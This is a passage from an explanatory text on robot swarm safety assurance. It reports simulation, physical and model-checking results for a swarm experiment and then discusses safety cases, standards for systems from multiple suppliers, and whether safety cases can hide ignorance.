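The same group later tested part of the cloakroom at several levels of detail in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Five robots wandered at random, looking for three carriers to bring back. No robot was allowed to enter the red zone around a fire exit, and at most one robot at a time could be in the amber zone surrounding the red zone.

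They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed simulator that included physics, and 5 with real robots. Each simulated trial lasted 200 seconds. They also used the simulation data to build probabilistic models of the swarm, which they checked with the PRISM model checker.

Robots entered the red zone at every level. PRISM also produced a counterexample from the simple simulator's data, with a violation at the eleventh time step. This was unsurprising, since the robots moved at random and had no beacon to mark the exit. But the time they spent near the exit differed considerably between levels.

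| Average time per trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

If the requirement had allowed up to 60 seconds in the red zone, the swarm would have passed in simulation and failed in reality. Abeywickrama and colleagues expected some difference, because small inaccuracies accumulate and the robots move at random. Five physical trials are too few to tell whether the difference came from chance or from a systematic error in the simulator. The cameras also lost sight of robots under carriers, once for almost 23 seconds.

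The formal models also showed that robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding one another than working. This could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving but get nothing done. The researchers planned to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour. However, the agreement between the models and the simulations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were based on simulation data and would share any errors in it.

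### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Its writers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. Each of the six stages in AERoS produces one part of the argument.

A safety case for delivery robots with automatic brakes might include these claims:

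| Claim | Evidence | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The robots stop before they touch | A proof about braking distances | Good grip, and sensors that detect other robots at four metres |
| The grip and sensors are good enough | Physical tests | Conditions stay like those in the tests |
| Robots slow down if the grip gets worse | A monitor that measures braking during routine stops | The monitor works and reacts in time |
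| Thirty robots create no other hazard | Searches of simulated runs | The simulator can reproduce the hazard, and somebody recognises it |

The tests support an assumption of the proof, and the monitor checks that the assumption remains true. The last claim is the weakest, because failing to find unknown hazards does not show that there are none.

Farrell and colleagues report that researchers still have no agreed way to combine proofs, simulations and physical tests into one convincing argument. It is also unclear how much confidence each method should add, whether different methods have verified the same property, and how many tests are enough. Farrell and colleagues hope for standard templates for evidence within ten years and reusable argument patterns within twenty. They also want safety cases to be updated with results from monitors and new tests as the system changes.

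### Standards for systems from different suppliers

Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the ISO safety standards for service and industrial robots covered individual robots, but not hazards that emerge from a swarm. None of the newer standards and guidance they listed on autonomy and machine learning was aimed at swarms, they found. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues still considered existing standards poorly suited to systems that learn and adapt in open environments.

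The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's guidance *Controlling interactions with other systems* warns that a robot or autonomous system that is safe by itself may still behave unsafely because of its interactions with other systems, including those under human control. The guidance's two objectives are to identify how such interactions could cause unsafe behaviour and to manage them so that they do not.

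A supplier can hardly meet either objective for systems it has never seen. US aviation rules address part of this problem by requiring certification of the complete aircraft, even when the regulator has already approved its engines or other parts. A warehouse operator could similarly require evidence about its whole fleet. But no single company assembles the mix of driverless cars on a public street, so it is less obvious who should write the safety case for that mix.

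### Can a safety case hide ignorance?

Critics object that a tidy safety case can make a system look better understood than it is. Its writers want to show that the system is safe, so they may choose evidence that supports this conclusion. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tests and test conditions can bias the evidence. A hazard that nobody thought of also leaves no visible gap in the argument.

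The doorway robots could have had an impressive safety case the day before they collided, including a correct proof about their original policies and a record of 300 safe meetings. The safety case could still have left out the possibility that both robots might drop their precautions on the same night.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that the engineers would have known no more without one, and that a written argument gives reviewers something specific to challenge. A reviewer might notice that the 300 meetings are good evidence only if the robots' policies stay the same, and ask what ensures this. This reply is convincing only if the reviewers are independent and the writers record their doubts as well as their evidence. For learning systems, the writers should also say when the argument stops being valid, for example as soon as any robot in the group installs an update.
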